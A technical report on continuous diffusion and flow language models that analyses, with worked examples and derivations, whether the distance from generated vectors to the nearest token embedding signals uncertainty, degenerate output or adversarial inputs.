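# Distance to the nearest token embedding as a warning sign in continuous text generation

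## How a continuous text generator turns vectors into tokens

Some language models first compute a vector, a list of real numbers, for each position in the text, and then convert each vector to a token, the unit in which language models read and write. The nearest-token distance is the distance between such a vector and the closest vector that stands for an actual token. The larger this distance, the more the conversion changes the model's output. A large distance could be read as a sign that the model is unsure, that the text is broken, or possibly that there is an attack.

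### From noise to vectors

A token is a short string such as "tea", "ing" or a comma. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts typical vocabularies at about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Neural networks compute with numbers, so a model stores a vector for each token in an embedding table. Most familiar chatbots are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right, computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one, and starting again with the longer text. Because they pick a token directly, they don't need a separate step to convert a vector into a token.

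Diffusion models and the closely related flow models start from random noise and usually work on all positions at once. During training, the developers take real text, look up its vectors, and mix in Gaussian noise. In the common linear recipe, the mixture is z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, where x is the clean vector, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all text). A network called the denoiser learns to predict x from z. To generate text, the sampler starts with pure noise, runs the denoiser to get an estimate x̂ of the clean vector, takes a step towards it, and repeats. *ELF* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the direction of that step as (x̂ − z)/(1 − t). This produces one vector per position. Rounding then converts each vector to a token by taking the nearest row of the embedding table, taking the row with the largest dot product, or running a learned decoder.

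A noisy vector is usually compatible with several tokens, so the estimate x̂ is typically an average of their embeddings, weighted by each token's probability given the noisy input. This average, called the posterior mean, is the best guess in the least-squares sense. *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) computes it explicitly. The network outputs a probability for every token, and the sampler multiplies those probabilities by the embedding table to get the vector it steers towards.

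Dieleman (2026), who helped build two of the early systems, recounts the history of this approach in *Continuous diffusion language models*. It took off in 2022 with Diffusion-LM, and several variants followed within months. After 2023, nearly all new work on diffusion for language used discrete methods, which corrupt the tokens themselves by masking or swapping them. Dieleman tentatively suggests that this happened because ChatGPT had shifted attention from elegance to performance, and because a May 2023 study of a continuous model called Plaid had found it 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive baseline. Hybrids appeared in the second half of 2025, and purely continuous models returned in large numbers in 2026. Dieleman attributes the return mainly to the fact that developers can compress a continuous sampler into very few steps, whereas discrete samplers lose the correlations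 between tokens they produce simultaneously.

### One position, followed to the end

Take a vocabulary of three tokens in two dimensions, with made-up numbers.

| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) |
| coffee | (0.6, 0.8) |
| gravel | (−1, 0) |

Suppose the sampler takes only two steps and starts from the noise vector (−0.5, 1.0). The denoiser assigns probability 0.4 to "tea", 0.4 to "coffee" and 0.2 to "gravel", so the posterior mean is (0.44, 0.32). The sampler moves halfway there, to (−0.03, 0.66). The denoiser runs again on this less noisy input and now assigns 0.7 to "tea", 0.3 to "coffee" and 0 to "gravel", so the new mean is (0.88, 0.24). The last step goes all the way to this mean, so the generated vector is (0.88, 0.24).

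That vector lies 0.27 from "tea", 0.63 from "coffee" and 1.90 from "gravel". The nearest-token distance is therefore 0.27, and rounding yields "tea". The rounding error, which is the distance from the generated vector to the token vector that replaces it, is also 0.27. The two would differ if a decoder chose a token other than the nearest. A large rounding error does not by itself make the token wrong.

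The margin is how far the chosen token is ahead of the runner-up. It is 0.63 − 0.27 = 0.36 in distance and 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16 in dot products, so anyone who reports a margin has to say which kind. The top probability, which the model gives to its most likely token, is 0.7. If the remaining 0.3 had gone to "gravel" instead of "coffee", the distance would have been 0.60 rather than 0.27, so distance can change even when the top probability doesn't.

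The generated vector has a norm, or length, of 0.91, which is ordinary shrinkage from the length of 1 that every row of the table has. *Clock Diffusion* (2026) describes a model with unit-length rows and notes that a weighted average of them can never be longer than 1. Norm drift is a change in length, in either direction, away from the range typical of token embeddings. For example, a vector at (1.8, 0) has the same direction as "tea" but lies 0.8 away from it.

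### Four kinds of output

Whether anyone can compute such a distance for a real system depends on what its vectors represent.

The example follows the per-token design, in which each token has one fixed embedding and the sampler aims at those embeddings. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, learned the embeddings together with the denoiser and added a trainable rounding step that picks the most probable word at each position. In early versions, the vectors often did not correspond to a single word. In this design, the distance to the nearest embedding can always be computed, even if the model doesn't use it. LangFlow, for instance, runs its network one last time and takes the most probable token without looking up the nearest embedding. The scale of the distance depends on the length chosen for the embeddings, so a cut-off of 0.3 tuned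 on one model can't be carried over to a model that uses a different length. *Clock Diffusion* uses embeddings of length 1, while *Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes embeddings of length 0.1·√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

One-hot models don't use learned embeddings. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Language Models*, represent each token as a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and round by taking the largest entry. The noisy vectors can lie anywhere, but the denoiser outputs a list of probabilities, which lies on the simplex, the set of all non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1. The corners of the simplex are the tokens. The distance to the nearest corner is well defined and can be interpreted directly in terms of probability. Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design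 Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, measured the denoiser's predictions along the sampling path and found some uncertainty at every point, so this distance never reaches zero.

Contextual embeddings are harder to compare with a table of token embeddings. In Hu and colleagues' ELF, a pretrained encoder reads the whole sentence and produces vectors that also depend on the neighbouring tokens. "Bank" therefore has one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan", so no single row of the table is the right target. At the last step, the denoising network switches to a decoding mode and outputs token scores. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) calls this complete mapping the native decoder and distinguishes it from a nearest-neighbour lookup in the token table of T5, the language model that supplies ELF's encoder. The paper uses that lookup only to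 probe the geometry.

A decoder can recover many more tokens when it uses context. In *CoDAR*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two decoders to recover tokens from 768-dimensional vectors. A linear classifier that saw one position at a time got 29.7% of the tokens right. A Transformer that saw the whole sequence of vectors, plus the tokens it had already recovered, got 91.5%. Shen, Zhao and colleagues argue that with such a decoder, the generator no longer has to land on a token embedding, as long as the context determines the token. The distance to the nearest token embedding can still be computed, but it may be irrelevant.

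Some models predict vectors one after another from left to right. *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) does this with one vector per token and a fixed table whose rows all have the same length. The model may refine a vector over several steps before it takes the row with the largest dot product, which is also the nearest row because the rows have equal length. The distance to the nearest token embedding can therefore be measured, and Naparstek describes uncertainty as something that distance in embedding space can express. The paper's measurements complicate this a little, because over the refinement steps the vectors move towards the centre of a shrinking cloud of plausible tokens rather than towards any one of them.

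Shao and colleagues' model, CALM, also generates from left to right, but each of its vectors encodes a chunk of several tokens, which an autoencoder (a paired compressor and decompressor) unpacks. This leaves no per-token table to measure distance against, and a table of chunks would be hard to build because a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows about 10¹⁸ different chunks of four. Shao and colleagues also found that the effect of moving a vector a given distance depends on how the autoencoder was trained. When they trained it only to reconstruct its input, tiny errors in a vector could decode to completely unrelated text. After they added noise and other regularisation to the training, the decoder recovered more than 99.9% of tokens from substantially perturbed vectors.

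### The monitor as a procedure

*Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states in its review of continuous methods that the path from noise to text may cross regions that correspond to no meaningful token, and that the final projection onto tokens adds its own error. A monitor on the distance to the nearest token embedding would try to catch these problems as they happen.

1. Run the generator until it holds its final vectors, and stop before rounding.
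2. At each position, compute the distance from the generated vector to every row of the embedding table and keep the smallest.
3. Compare that number with a threshold fixed in advance, for example the level that 99% of positions in known good output stay below.
4. Flag the token if the distance exceeds the threshold. To judge a whole sequence, combine the distances (their mean, their maximum, or the share above the threshold) and flag the sequence on that basis.

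A monitor has to measure the distance before rounding by table lookup, because rounding replaces the vector with a row of the table, whose distance to the table is zero. In Naparstek's system, that row then goes back into the context for the next prediction. The monitor's designer also has to choose which vector to measure. LangFlow stops its sampler at a small but non-zero noise level and then runs the denoiser once more, so the designer could measure either the slightly noisy state or the final posterior mean. Leftover noise increases the noisy state's distance to the table in a way that is unrelated to the choice of token.

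A similar monitor is already in use for one-hot models. In *Posterior Refinement*, Agarwal, Shah and colleagues (2026) keep the tokens whose top probability exceeds a threshold and regenerate the rest. They interpret the rounding error as a proxy for the model's confidence and show that, for their two measures of this error, a threshold on the error is equivalent to a threshold on top probability. They use the threshold to improve the draft and do not report the flagged tokens to a human reader.

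### What each claim would need

The statement that a large distance is a warning sign combines three claims, and some could easily be true while others are false. A direct test of any of them takes vectors from a continuous generator, labels the cases good or bad by some means other than the distance, and measures how well the distance separates them. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random bad case has a larger distance than a random good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Other findings, such as rounding error falling as training improves a model, count as indirect evidence.

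One claim is that a large distance marks positions where the model has low confidence because it has spread its probability over several tokens, and is therefore more likely to be wrong. In training the true token is known, so Davis and colleagues can compute a decoding error rate, the share of positions where rounding the noisy vector gives the wrong token. Free-form generation has no true token, so the evidence has to come from tasks with checkable answers, such as Sudoku or programs that either run or fail. These tests should also compare distance with top probability, because many of these models already compute it and a distance that merely tracks it adds no information.

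A different claim concerns degenerate text, which is output that has collapsed into repetition, very few words or nothing. Degeneracy is a property of whole sequences, and it needs to be labelled carefully. Researchers often grade samples by generative perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a separate language model. Lower is supposed to be better, but repetitive text can also score low. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison on web text, a baseline that always took the most likely token reached a perplexity of 1.07, against 35.45 with ordinary sampling. Its entropy, a measure of the variety of tokens, had fallen from 5.58 to 1.65, a sign of collapse. A study that used perplexity alone would have labelled those samples good. Direct counts of repetition or human judgements would work better, and the test should include fluent text that loops, because a model stuck in a loop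 may well assign high probability to each token.

An adversarial vector is an input that someone has optimised to push a network into some behaviour. It may be off-manifold, meaning outside the region of vectors that the decoder or next network was trained to receive. Testing the claim that distance to the nearest token embedding reveals such vectors requires attacked and ordinary vectors from the same pipeline, and a count of false alarms at an acceptable threshold. The test also needs an attacker who knows about the monitor, because an attacker can also optimise the vector to stay close to a token embedding.

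## What the mathematics says a distance can measure

A generated vector can lie far from every token for two unrelated reasons: the denoiser may have averaged several plausible tokens, or the sampler may have stopped before removing all the noise. Averaging is a sign of uncertainty, but leftover noise often isn't, even though it can easily produce the larger distance in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

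Results from papers appear below with the paper's name. The other derivations and worked numbers are this report's own, and most are short enough to check by hand.

### Distance that comes from averaging

Write e_j for the embedding of token j, and p_j for the probability that token j is the right one given the noisy input. Suppose the denoiser has to answer with a single vector v, and training penalises the squared distance between v and the true token's embedding. The expected penalty is

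Σ p_j‖v − e_j‖² = Σ p_j‖e_j − m‖² + ‖v − m‖², where m = Σ p_j e_j.

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m, so the posterior mean is the best guess. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) uses this split to separate the error that no network could avoid from the error that better training could remove.

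The same equation gives the distance from m to any token. Put v = e_i and rearrange:

‖m − e_i‖² = Σ p_j‖e_j − e_i‖² − Σ p_j‖e_j − m‖².

The first sum is the average squared distance from token i to the candidates, and the second is the scatter of the candidates around their mean. In the earlier example, with 0.7 on "tea" and 0.3 on "coffee", the sums are 0.240 and 0.168. The difference is 0.072, and its square root is the distance of 0.27.

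A cruder bound is more useful for a monitor. Because the probabilities add up to 1, m − e_i equals Σ p_j(e_j − e_i), and token i itself contributes nothing to that sum. If D is the largest distance between any two rows of the table, then

‖m − e_i‖ ≤ D(1 − p_i).

In the example, D is 2, the distance from "tea" to "gravel". A probability of 0.7 on "tea" therefore keeps the vector within 0.60 of that embedding. The vector reaches that limit if the other 0.3 goes to "gravel".

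Reversing this reasoning gives what is probably the best mathematical argument for the monitor. If the nearest token is a distance δ away, every token is at least that far away, so no token can have a probability above 1 − δ/D. For unit-length embeddings, D is at most 2, so at a distance of 0.5 no token can have a probability above 75%. A large distance therefore proves that the probability is spread out, but a small distance doesn't prove that the model is confident, and a confident model can still be wrong.

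The proof requires the vector to be a weighted average of embeddings, which LangFlow's vectors are by construction. A network that outputs a vector directly, without this constraint, can only approximate m. The distance then also reflects the network's approximation error, so a large distance could simply result from poor regression. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) proves that a flow steered by weighted averages converges to token embeddings, and shows that this guarantee may fail when the output is unconstrained.

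Averaging also shortens vectors. For unit-length embeddings, putting v = 0 in the first equation gives ‖m‖² = 1 − Σ p_j‖e_j − m‖², so scatter among the candidates reduces the squared norm by the same amount. If the probability is spread evenly over k mutually orthogonal tokens, the norm is 1/√k and the distance to each token is √(1 − 1/k). Two tokens give a norm of 0.71 and a distance of 0.71, ten give 0.32 and 0.95, and a hundred give 0.10 and 0.995. Beyond ten tokens the distance barely grows but the norm keeps falling, so the norm is the better gauge of very wide uncertainty. An average can't be longer than the longest row, so norm drift beyond that length must have some other cause, such as noise or an unconstrained network.

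### Synonyms, and the many distributions behind one vector

The distance depends on which tokens share the probability as well as on how evenly they share it. Suppose two unit embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, as those of two synonyms might. They lie √(2 − 1.8) = 0.447 apart, so a 50/50 split between them puts the posterior mean 0.224 from each. Two orthogonal unit embeddings lie √2 apart, so the mean is 0.224 from the leading token when that token has a probability of 84%. A monitor would therefore give the same reading for an even split between similar tokens as for a fairly confident choice between dissimilar ones.

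This may be a flaw, depending on the candidates. If they are "big" and "large", the choice hardly matters, and a low distance is arguably more sensible than the warning that a top probability of 50% would give. But if a model has placed "7" and "8" just as close together, half of its answers could be wrong at a distance of 0.224.

How often this happens depends on the geometry of the embedding table, which depends on training. Davis and colleagues argue informally that cross-entropy training, which rewards the model for the probability it gives the true token, pushes each embedding away from those of tokens the model confuses it with. A squared-error term includes a pull in the opposite direction. For unit embeddings spread as widely as possible in d dimensions, they estimate that the typical cosine between two embeddings is on the order of 1/√d, or about 0.04 for 768 dimensions. Nearly all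 pairs in such a table are about √2 apart, so the distance to the nearest embedding depends almost entirely on the probabilities. Such a table can still contain a few close neighbours.

Even a perfectly measured vector doesn't determine the probabilities behind it. Jiang and colleagues show that when the vocabulary has more than d + 1 tokens, where d is the number of dimensions, different probability distributions can produce the same vector. One of their models has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 49,488 independent directions in which the probabilities can change without moving the vector (own arithmetic). Their example has two predictions that both average to the zero vector. The reconstruction errors are identical, but the half-Brier losses (half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot vector for the correct answer) are 0.27 and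 0.57.

Four unit embeddings pointing east, west, north and south reproduce those figures, with "east" as the true token. One prediction assigns them probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). Both predictions produce the same vector, at a distance of 1 from the nearest token, so the vector can't be used to tell which pair is more probable. A designer with access to the probabilities would do better to read them directly.

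### Distance that comes from leftover noise

Suppose the model has chosen token i, but the sampler has left Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, so that x = e_i + σε. Each of the d coordinates adds σ² on average to the squared distance, so x lies about σ√d from e_i. This distance varies little from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7σ in any high dimension.

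Whether nearest-embedding rounding still recovers token i is a separate matter. A rival j comes nearer than i only if the noise has carried x past the midpoint between them. Only the part of the noise along the line from e_i to e_j counts towards that, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. Therefore

P(j is nearer than i) = Φ(−‖e_i − e_j‖/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *CANDI*, derive the complementary probability, that i beats j, as part of an explanation of why continuous diffusion had lagged behind discrete methods on text.

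With d = 768, σ = 0.05 and orthogonal unit embeddings, the noisy vector lies 1.39 from its token. The chance that a given rival is nearer is Φ(−14.1), or about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the token is practically certain even with 50,000 such rivals. A noiseless 50/50 mixture of two orthogonal tokens lies only 0.71 from each. A monitor that flags distances above 1 would therefore flag the noisy vector but miss the mixture, even though only the mixture is ambiguous.

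The noise distance can grow without changing how recoverable the token is. If a developer pads every embedding with 768 zeros and adds noise to those coordinates too, the distance rises from 1.39 to 1.96, but every pairwise probability stays the same. One-hot vectors are the extreme case because they have one dimension for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and σ = 0.05, the noisy vector lies 11.2 from the correct token's vector, yet each other token has only about a 10⁻⁴⁵ chance of being closer to the noisy vector.

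Large vocabularies raise the total chance of error because any rival token might beat the correct one, i. Pynadath and colleagues extend their pairwise result to a whole embedding table by assuming the comparisons are independent and multiplying the probabilities that i beats each rival. The resulting chance of a correct token shrinks exponentially with vocabulary size. They support the assumption with simulations in which the learned embeddings of GPT-2, an older language model, behaved much like random ones.

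Davis and colleagues prove a formula for the chance that a given rival token is nearer than the true one, which holds for embeddings of any length. They don't multiply the results across rivals, because the comparisons share the same noise vector and so are not independent. For one-hot vectors, Pynadath and colleagues give an exact integral that accounts for the shared noise in the true token's coordinate. With 50,257 tokens and σ = 0.25, each rival has a 0.23% chance of being nearer. Treating the comparisons as independent would put the chance of an error at nearly 100%, but the exact integral gives about 59% (own arithmetic). Adding up the pairwise chances always gives an upper limit on the chance of an error, but here the sum exceeds 100% and is useless.

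Measurements on real samplers agree with the noise calculation. *ConvergeFlow* scales each token embedding by the share of clean signal in the sampler's state, then divides the distance between the state and the scaled embedding by σ√d. If leftover noise explains the distance, this ratio should be 1 for the nearest token. Jiang and colleagues tracked the same ratio over 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Early on, when the noise dominated, it was about 1 for both the nearest and second-nearest tokens. As the noise fell, it stayed close to 1 for the nearest token and rose to 7.91 for the second-nearest.

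So the normalised nearest-token distance is about the same when nothing has been decided as when the token is settled. Only the second-nearest token distinguishes the two cases. The figure of 7.91 also suggests how closely packed the token embeddings are. If it belongs to the lowest noise level plotted, the second-nearest token has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the chosen token (own arithmetic), so the synonym example is plausible.

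Real states can combine both causes. Davis and colleagues show that in a one-hot flow, the state during sampling equals some leftover starting noise plus a weighted average of the denoiser's predictions so far. For a vector of the form m + σε, the squared distance to e_i is on average ‖m − e_i‖² + σ²d. With 768 dimensions and σ = 0.05, the noise contributes 1.92 and a 50/50 split between orthogonal tokens contributes 0.5. A designer who knows σ could subtract the noise term and still detect the split, because the noise term fluctuates by only about 0.1. At σ = 0.2 the noise contributes 30.7 and fluctuates by about 1.6, which is too much for the 0.5 to be detectable.

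It is usually better to measure distance from the denoiser's output, which estimates the posterior mean, than from the noisy state. Davis and colleagues compare the two under idealised assumptions, including a perfect denoiser and unit-length embeddings. After rescaling, the noisy state has an expected squared error of d divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, where d is the embedding dimension. The posterior mean has an error of at most 1, with no explicit dependence on d, so its advantage grows in proportion to the dimension. A monitor that uses the posterior mean avoids most of the noise problem, but the ambiguity about synonyms remains.

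### Why the margin escapes the reversal, and what it misses

The margin compares two tokens from the same vector, so whatever affects both distances equally cancels. In squared distances, the lead of token i over token j is

‖x − e_j‖² − ‖x − e_i‖² = 2x·(e_i − e_j) + ‖e_j‖² − ‖e_i‖².

The ‖x‖² terms cancel, which removes all the noise perpendicular to the line between the two tokens. In the noisy example above, the squared margin over a given rival averages 2, the same as for a clean vector, while for the 50/50 mixture it is 0. The margin therefore ranks the noisy vector and the mixture correctly, where the distance reversed them. A margin in unsquared distance also ranks them correctly, but noise reduces it, over a typical rival, from 1.41 for a clean vector to about 0.59.

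Bayes' rule makes the connection with confidence exact. In the Gaussian model that Jiang and colleagues use, the probability of a token is proportional to its probability given the surrounding noisy text, multiplied by exp(−‖x − e_i‖²/2σ²), with the embeddings scaled to match the signal. Dividing the expression for token i by the one for token j gives (own arithmetic)

log-odds of i over j = log-odds from the context + squared margin/2σ².

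The nearest-token distance does not appear in this formula. With a squared margin of 2 and σ = 0.05, the margin term is 400, and no realistic context could outweigh it. With σ = 0.5, the term is 4, which corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1, so a context that favoured the other token by 100 to 1 would reverse the choice.

A margin measured on the noisy state therefore does not reflect the context. A low margin may also only mean that the token has a near-synonym, since a vector exactly on a token whose closest neighbour has a cosine of 0.9 has a squared margin of just 0.2. Nor does the margin show how the remaining probability is divided among the tokens below the runner-up.

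Outward norm drift can even raise the margin. If a unit vector on a token grows to length 1.8, as in the earlier drift example, its squared margin over an orthogonal rival rises from 2 to 3.6. The vector may now be off-manifold, which would show up in the distance but not in the margin. This difference matters for adversarial vectors.

The table collects the cases so far, all with unit-length embeddings. Rivals are orthogonal unless the row says otherwise.

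| Generated vector | Top probability | Nearest-token distance | Squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on a token | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 84/16 split | 0.84 | 0.224 | 1.37 |
| 50/50 split, cosine 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0 |
| 50/50 split | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Even split over ten tokens | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One token plus noise, d = 768, σ = 0.05 | practically 1 | 1.39 | about 2 |
| One token stretched to length 1.8 | not determined by the vector | 0.8 | 3.6 |

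### One-hot outputs, where the choice of distance matters

One-hot models place every pair of tokens equally far apart, so synonyms cause no trouble. Agarwal and colleagues can treat a threshold on rounding error as a threshold on top probability because both their error measures depend only on the top probability.

Let q be the predicted distribution, p its largest entry, and e the corner of the simplex that has a 1 in that position. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute differences between entries. The top entry differs from 1 by 1 − p. The others differ from 0 by their own values, which also add up to 1 − p. Hence

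‖q − e‖₁ = 2(1 − p).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. From the corner to the prediction, it is Σ e_v log(e_v/q_v). Every term with e_v = 0 drops out, and the one that is left gives

KL(e‖q) = −log p.

The ℓ1 and KL errors both fall strictly as p rises, and both reach zero at p = 1. Requiring p ≥ 0.999 is therefore the same as requiring an ℓ1 error of at most 0.002, or a KL error of at most about 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues observe that incorrect Sudoku entries have high rounding error, which is equivalent to those entries having low top probability.

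The ordinary Euclidean distance depends on both the top probability p and how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens (own arithmetic). Its square is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squares of the other probabilities. The distribution (0.6, 0.4) lies √(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.566 from its nearest corner. A distribution with the same top probability but 0.1 on each of four other tokens lies √(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.447 away.

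A distribution with a lower top probability can be closer to its nearest token embedding than one with a higher top probability. With 0.5 on one token and 0.05 on each of ten others, the distance is 0.524, which is smaller than the distance for (0.6, 0.4).

The disagreement is limited, however. For a given p, the Euclidean distance is largest when a single rival holds the entire remainder, which gives √2(1 − p), and it is never smaller than 1 − p. A distance of δ therefore means that 1 − p lies between δ/√2 and δ. Close to a corner, this is nearly as good as knowing p. The Euclidean distance also depends on how the remainder is divided, which the top probability does not show. For the same p, it is larger with one strong rival than with many weak ones. Whether this makes it a better predictor of errors has to be tested by experiment.

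### Unequal norms

When token embeddings differ in length, the nearest embedding and the one with the largest dot product can belong to different tokens. Expanding the squared distance shows that the nearest embedding maximises x·e_j − ½‖e_j‖², whereas the dot-product rule maximises x·e_j alone and therefore favours long embeddings.

In the earlier "tea" and "coffee" example, doubling the length of "coffee" moves it from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6). The generated vector stays at (0.88, 0.24).

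| Token | Embedding | Distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| coffee | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.40 | 1.44 |

The vector is closer to "tea" but has a larger dot product with "coffee". If the model rounds by dot product, the nearest-token distance is 0.27 but the rounding error is 1.40. Even for a vector exactly on the embedding of "tea", the monitor would report a distance of zero while the model output "coffee", because the vector's dot product is 1 with "tea" and 1.2 with "coffee".

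Unequal norms also weaken the link between distance and probability. In an embedding table with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), a 50/50 split between the first two tokens averages to the third row, so the distance to the nearest embedding is zero even though that token has zero probability. This can't happen if all rows are distinct and have the same norm, because any average of two or more of them is strictly shorter than the rows themselves.

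A related error can arise partway through sampling. Davis and colleagues write the partly noisy vector as γe_i + (1 − γ)ε, where γ is the share of clean signal, and compare it with the unscaled embedding table. Their formula for the average difference in squared distance includes the norms of both tokens' embeddings, so a low γ can favour a rival with a shorter embedding. Suppose that γ is 0.5, the true embedding has length 2, and a rival of length 1 lies at an angle of 60° to it. The signal part of the vector is then at distance 1 from both, so with any amount of noise, either token is equally likely to be nearer (own arithmetic). A monitor of intermediate states should scale the table first, as *ConvergeFlow* and Jiang and colleagues do.

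### How far a vector can move before the token changes

So far, rounding has meant a table lookup. A native decoder such as ELF's is a neural network, and the boundaries between its tokens needn't lie halfway between embeddings. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma apply a standard argument from research on classifier robustness to give a condition that covers such decoders.

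Suppose the decoder selects token i at a vector h, and its score for i exceeds the runner-up's by a margin g. Suppose also that anywhere within a radius R of h, the lead of i over any rival changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then every move shorter than

r = min{R, g/L}

leaves the token unchanged. The proof takes one step: a move of length s can reduce the lead by at most Ls, which is less than g as long as s is less than g/L.

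The sensitivity constant L is necessary because the margin alone has no fixed scale. If a developer multiplies all the decoder's scores by ten, every margin becomes ten times larger, but no decision boundary moves. L also becomes ten times larger, so g/L stays the same. Raw margins from two decoders are therefore not comparable, and a larger margin doesn't imply that the vector is farther from a boundary.

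The radius R matters because a sensitivity measured close to h may not hold farther away. Du and Ma give the example of a lead equal to 1 + x − 100x². Between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, the lead changes by at most 3 per unit. Dividing the lead of 1 at x = 0 by 3 would give a safe distance of 0.33, but at x = 0.2 the lead is already −2.8 and the token has changed. Since the limit of 3 was measured only within 0.01 of x = 0, it can only show that moves of up to 0.01 are safe.

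For a decoder that selects the nearest embedding, with squared-distance scores and orthogonal unit embeddings, a vector on its token has a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 2√2. The safe radius is therefore 0.71, half the distance to the rival token, which agrees with Du and Ma's result for this simplified decoder. In the earlier example, the leftover noise moved the vector by 1.39, almost twice the safe radius, but the token was still practically certain.

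This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's guarantee covers even the worst direction, and random noise in 768 dimensions hardly ever points that way. An attacker, however, can choose that direction. A move of just over 0.71 straight towards the rival changes the token, while a random move of 1.39 almost never does (own arithmetic). This is a problem for any monitor that relies on distance alone, because the harmless vector has the larger distance.

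For ELF, Du and Ma approximate the radius locally by dividing the margin between the top two tokens by the length of its gradient, rather than estimating valid pairs of R and L. They found cases where the token changed inside the predicted radius, and they treat their margin measurements as diagnostics, not guarantees.

In the theorem, h stands for the vectors at all positions together, because the native decoder uses context. Du and Ma held eight vectors in each sequence fixed and disturbed the vectors around them. At one strength of disturbance, between 1.07% and 2.44% of the tokens at the fixed positions changed, depending on the model and sampler, even though the distance from those vectors to the embedding table did not change.

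*A Step in the Right Place* (2026) directly tests whether direction matters in a trained decoder. It compares sampling runs that use 16 network evaluations with reference runs that use 64 and start from the same noise. Distance here is measured between generated vectors, not from a vector to a token. The experiment covered 96 error directions at several error sizes on XSum, a news summarisation dataset. For large errors, distance correlated strongly with the KL divergence between the decoded token distributions. Near the reference, distance was not an adequate guide because it ignores direction. A formula that weights each direction by the decoder's local sensitivity helps to explain the difference.

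## Training studies of rounding error and norm drift

The distance from a generated vector to the nearest token embedding depends on how developers trained the denoiser and where training placed the embeddings. Studies that compare training methods offer evidence on both. Most of them score the finished text, not the distances, so their evidence about using distance as a warning sign is indirect.

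### Diffusion-LM and its two remedies

Li and colleagues found in 2022 that the vectors produced by their model, Diffusion-LM, did not settle on a single word. Ideally, the last denoising steps would place each vector exactly on a word embedding, leaving no doubt about which word to pick. The model learned its embeddings from scratch, with 16 dimensions for restaurant reviews and 128 for five-sentence stories, and trained with 2,000 noise levels.

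Li and colleagues suspected that the training target was the cause. They write x₀ for the clean vector and x_t for a version whose noise grows with t. The original loss trained the network to predict the mean of x_{t−1}, a slightly less noisy version of its input x_t. For most values of t, that target is still noisy. The requirement that x₀ match a word embedding appears only in the few loss terms with t near 0, and the model needed careful tuning before those terms had enough influence.

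Their first remedy was to make the network predict the clean vector at every noise level, with the loss

Σ_t ‖f(x_t, t) − x₀‖².

Every term of the loss now contains the embedding itself. At high noise the best prediction is still an average of several word embeddings, but little uncertainty should remain by the last steps. Li and colleagues report that models trained with this loss quickly learned to centre x₀ on a word embedding.

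They compared predicting x₀ with predicting the noise, the usual choice for image generators, and scored 500 samples with a fine-tuned GPT-2. Predicting x₀ worked well at every embedding size they tried, while predicting the noise worked at small sizes but text quality collapsed at larger ones. They charted text quality but did not measure how far the vectors lay from the embedding table.

The second remedy, clamping, changes the sampler. After each prediction, the sampler replaces the predicted vector with its nearest word embedding and only then adds noise for the next step:

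x_{t−1} = √ᾱ · Clamp(f(x_t, t)) + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where ᾱ sets the share of signal and ε is fresh noise. Li and colleagues say that this makes the predictions more precise and reduces rounding errors, but none of their ablations isolates it.

Clamping can commit the sampler to a token too early. In the three-token example, the first posterior mean was (0.44, 0.32), with "tea" and "coffee" tied at a probability of 0.4. This mean is 0.51 from "coffee" and 0.64 from "tea", because the remaining 0.2 probability on "gravel" pulls it away from "tea". Clamping would turn it into "coffee", and the sampler would move to (0.05, 0.90) instead of (−0.03, 0.66). The unclamped run ended on "tea". Li and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested that developers could start clamping at a later step, although they found that clamping throughout did little harm.

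In *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022) tried clamping in their model, CDCD, and found that it worked less well than leaving the prediction unclamped. They consider the sampler's ability to keep several tokens open until the very end an advantage of continuous diffusion, and clamping removes that ability.

Like the final rounding, clamping removes the distance that a monitor would measure, so the monitor would have to record each prediction before the clamp. Even then, later distances would partly reflect earlier clamps. In the example, the clamped state lies 0.56 from "coffee", compared with 0.65 without clamping, so the next prediction would probably favour "coffee" more strongly. A small distance near the end could therefore result from a choice that the sampler forced at the start.

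### Why the table collapses or grows

An image generator's clean data stay fixed during training, but a text generator that learns its embeddings changes its own targets and can reduce its loss by moving them to unhelpful positions.

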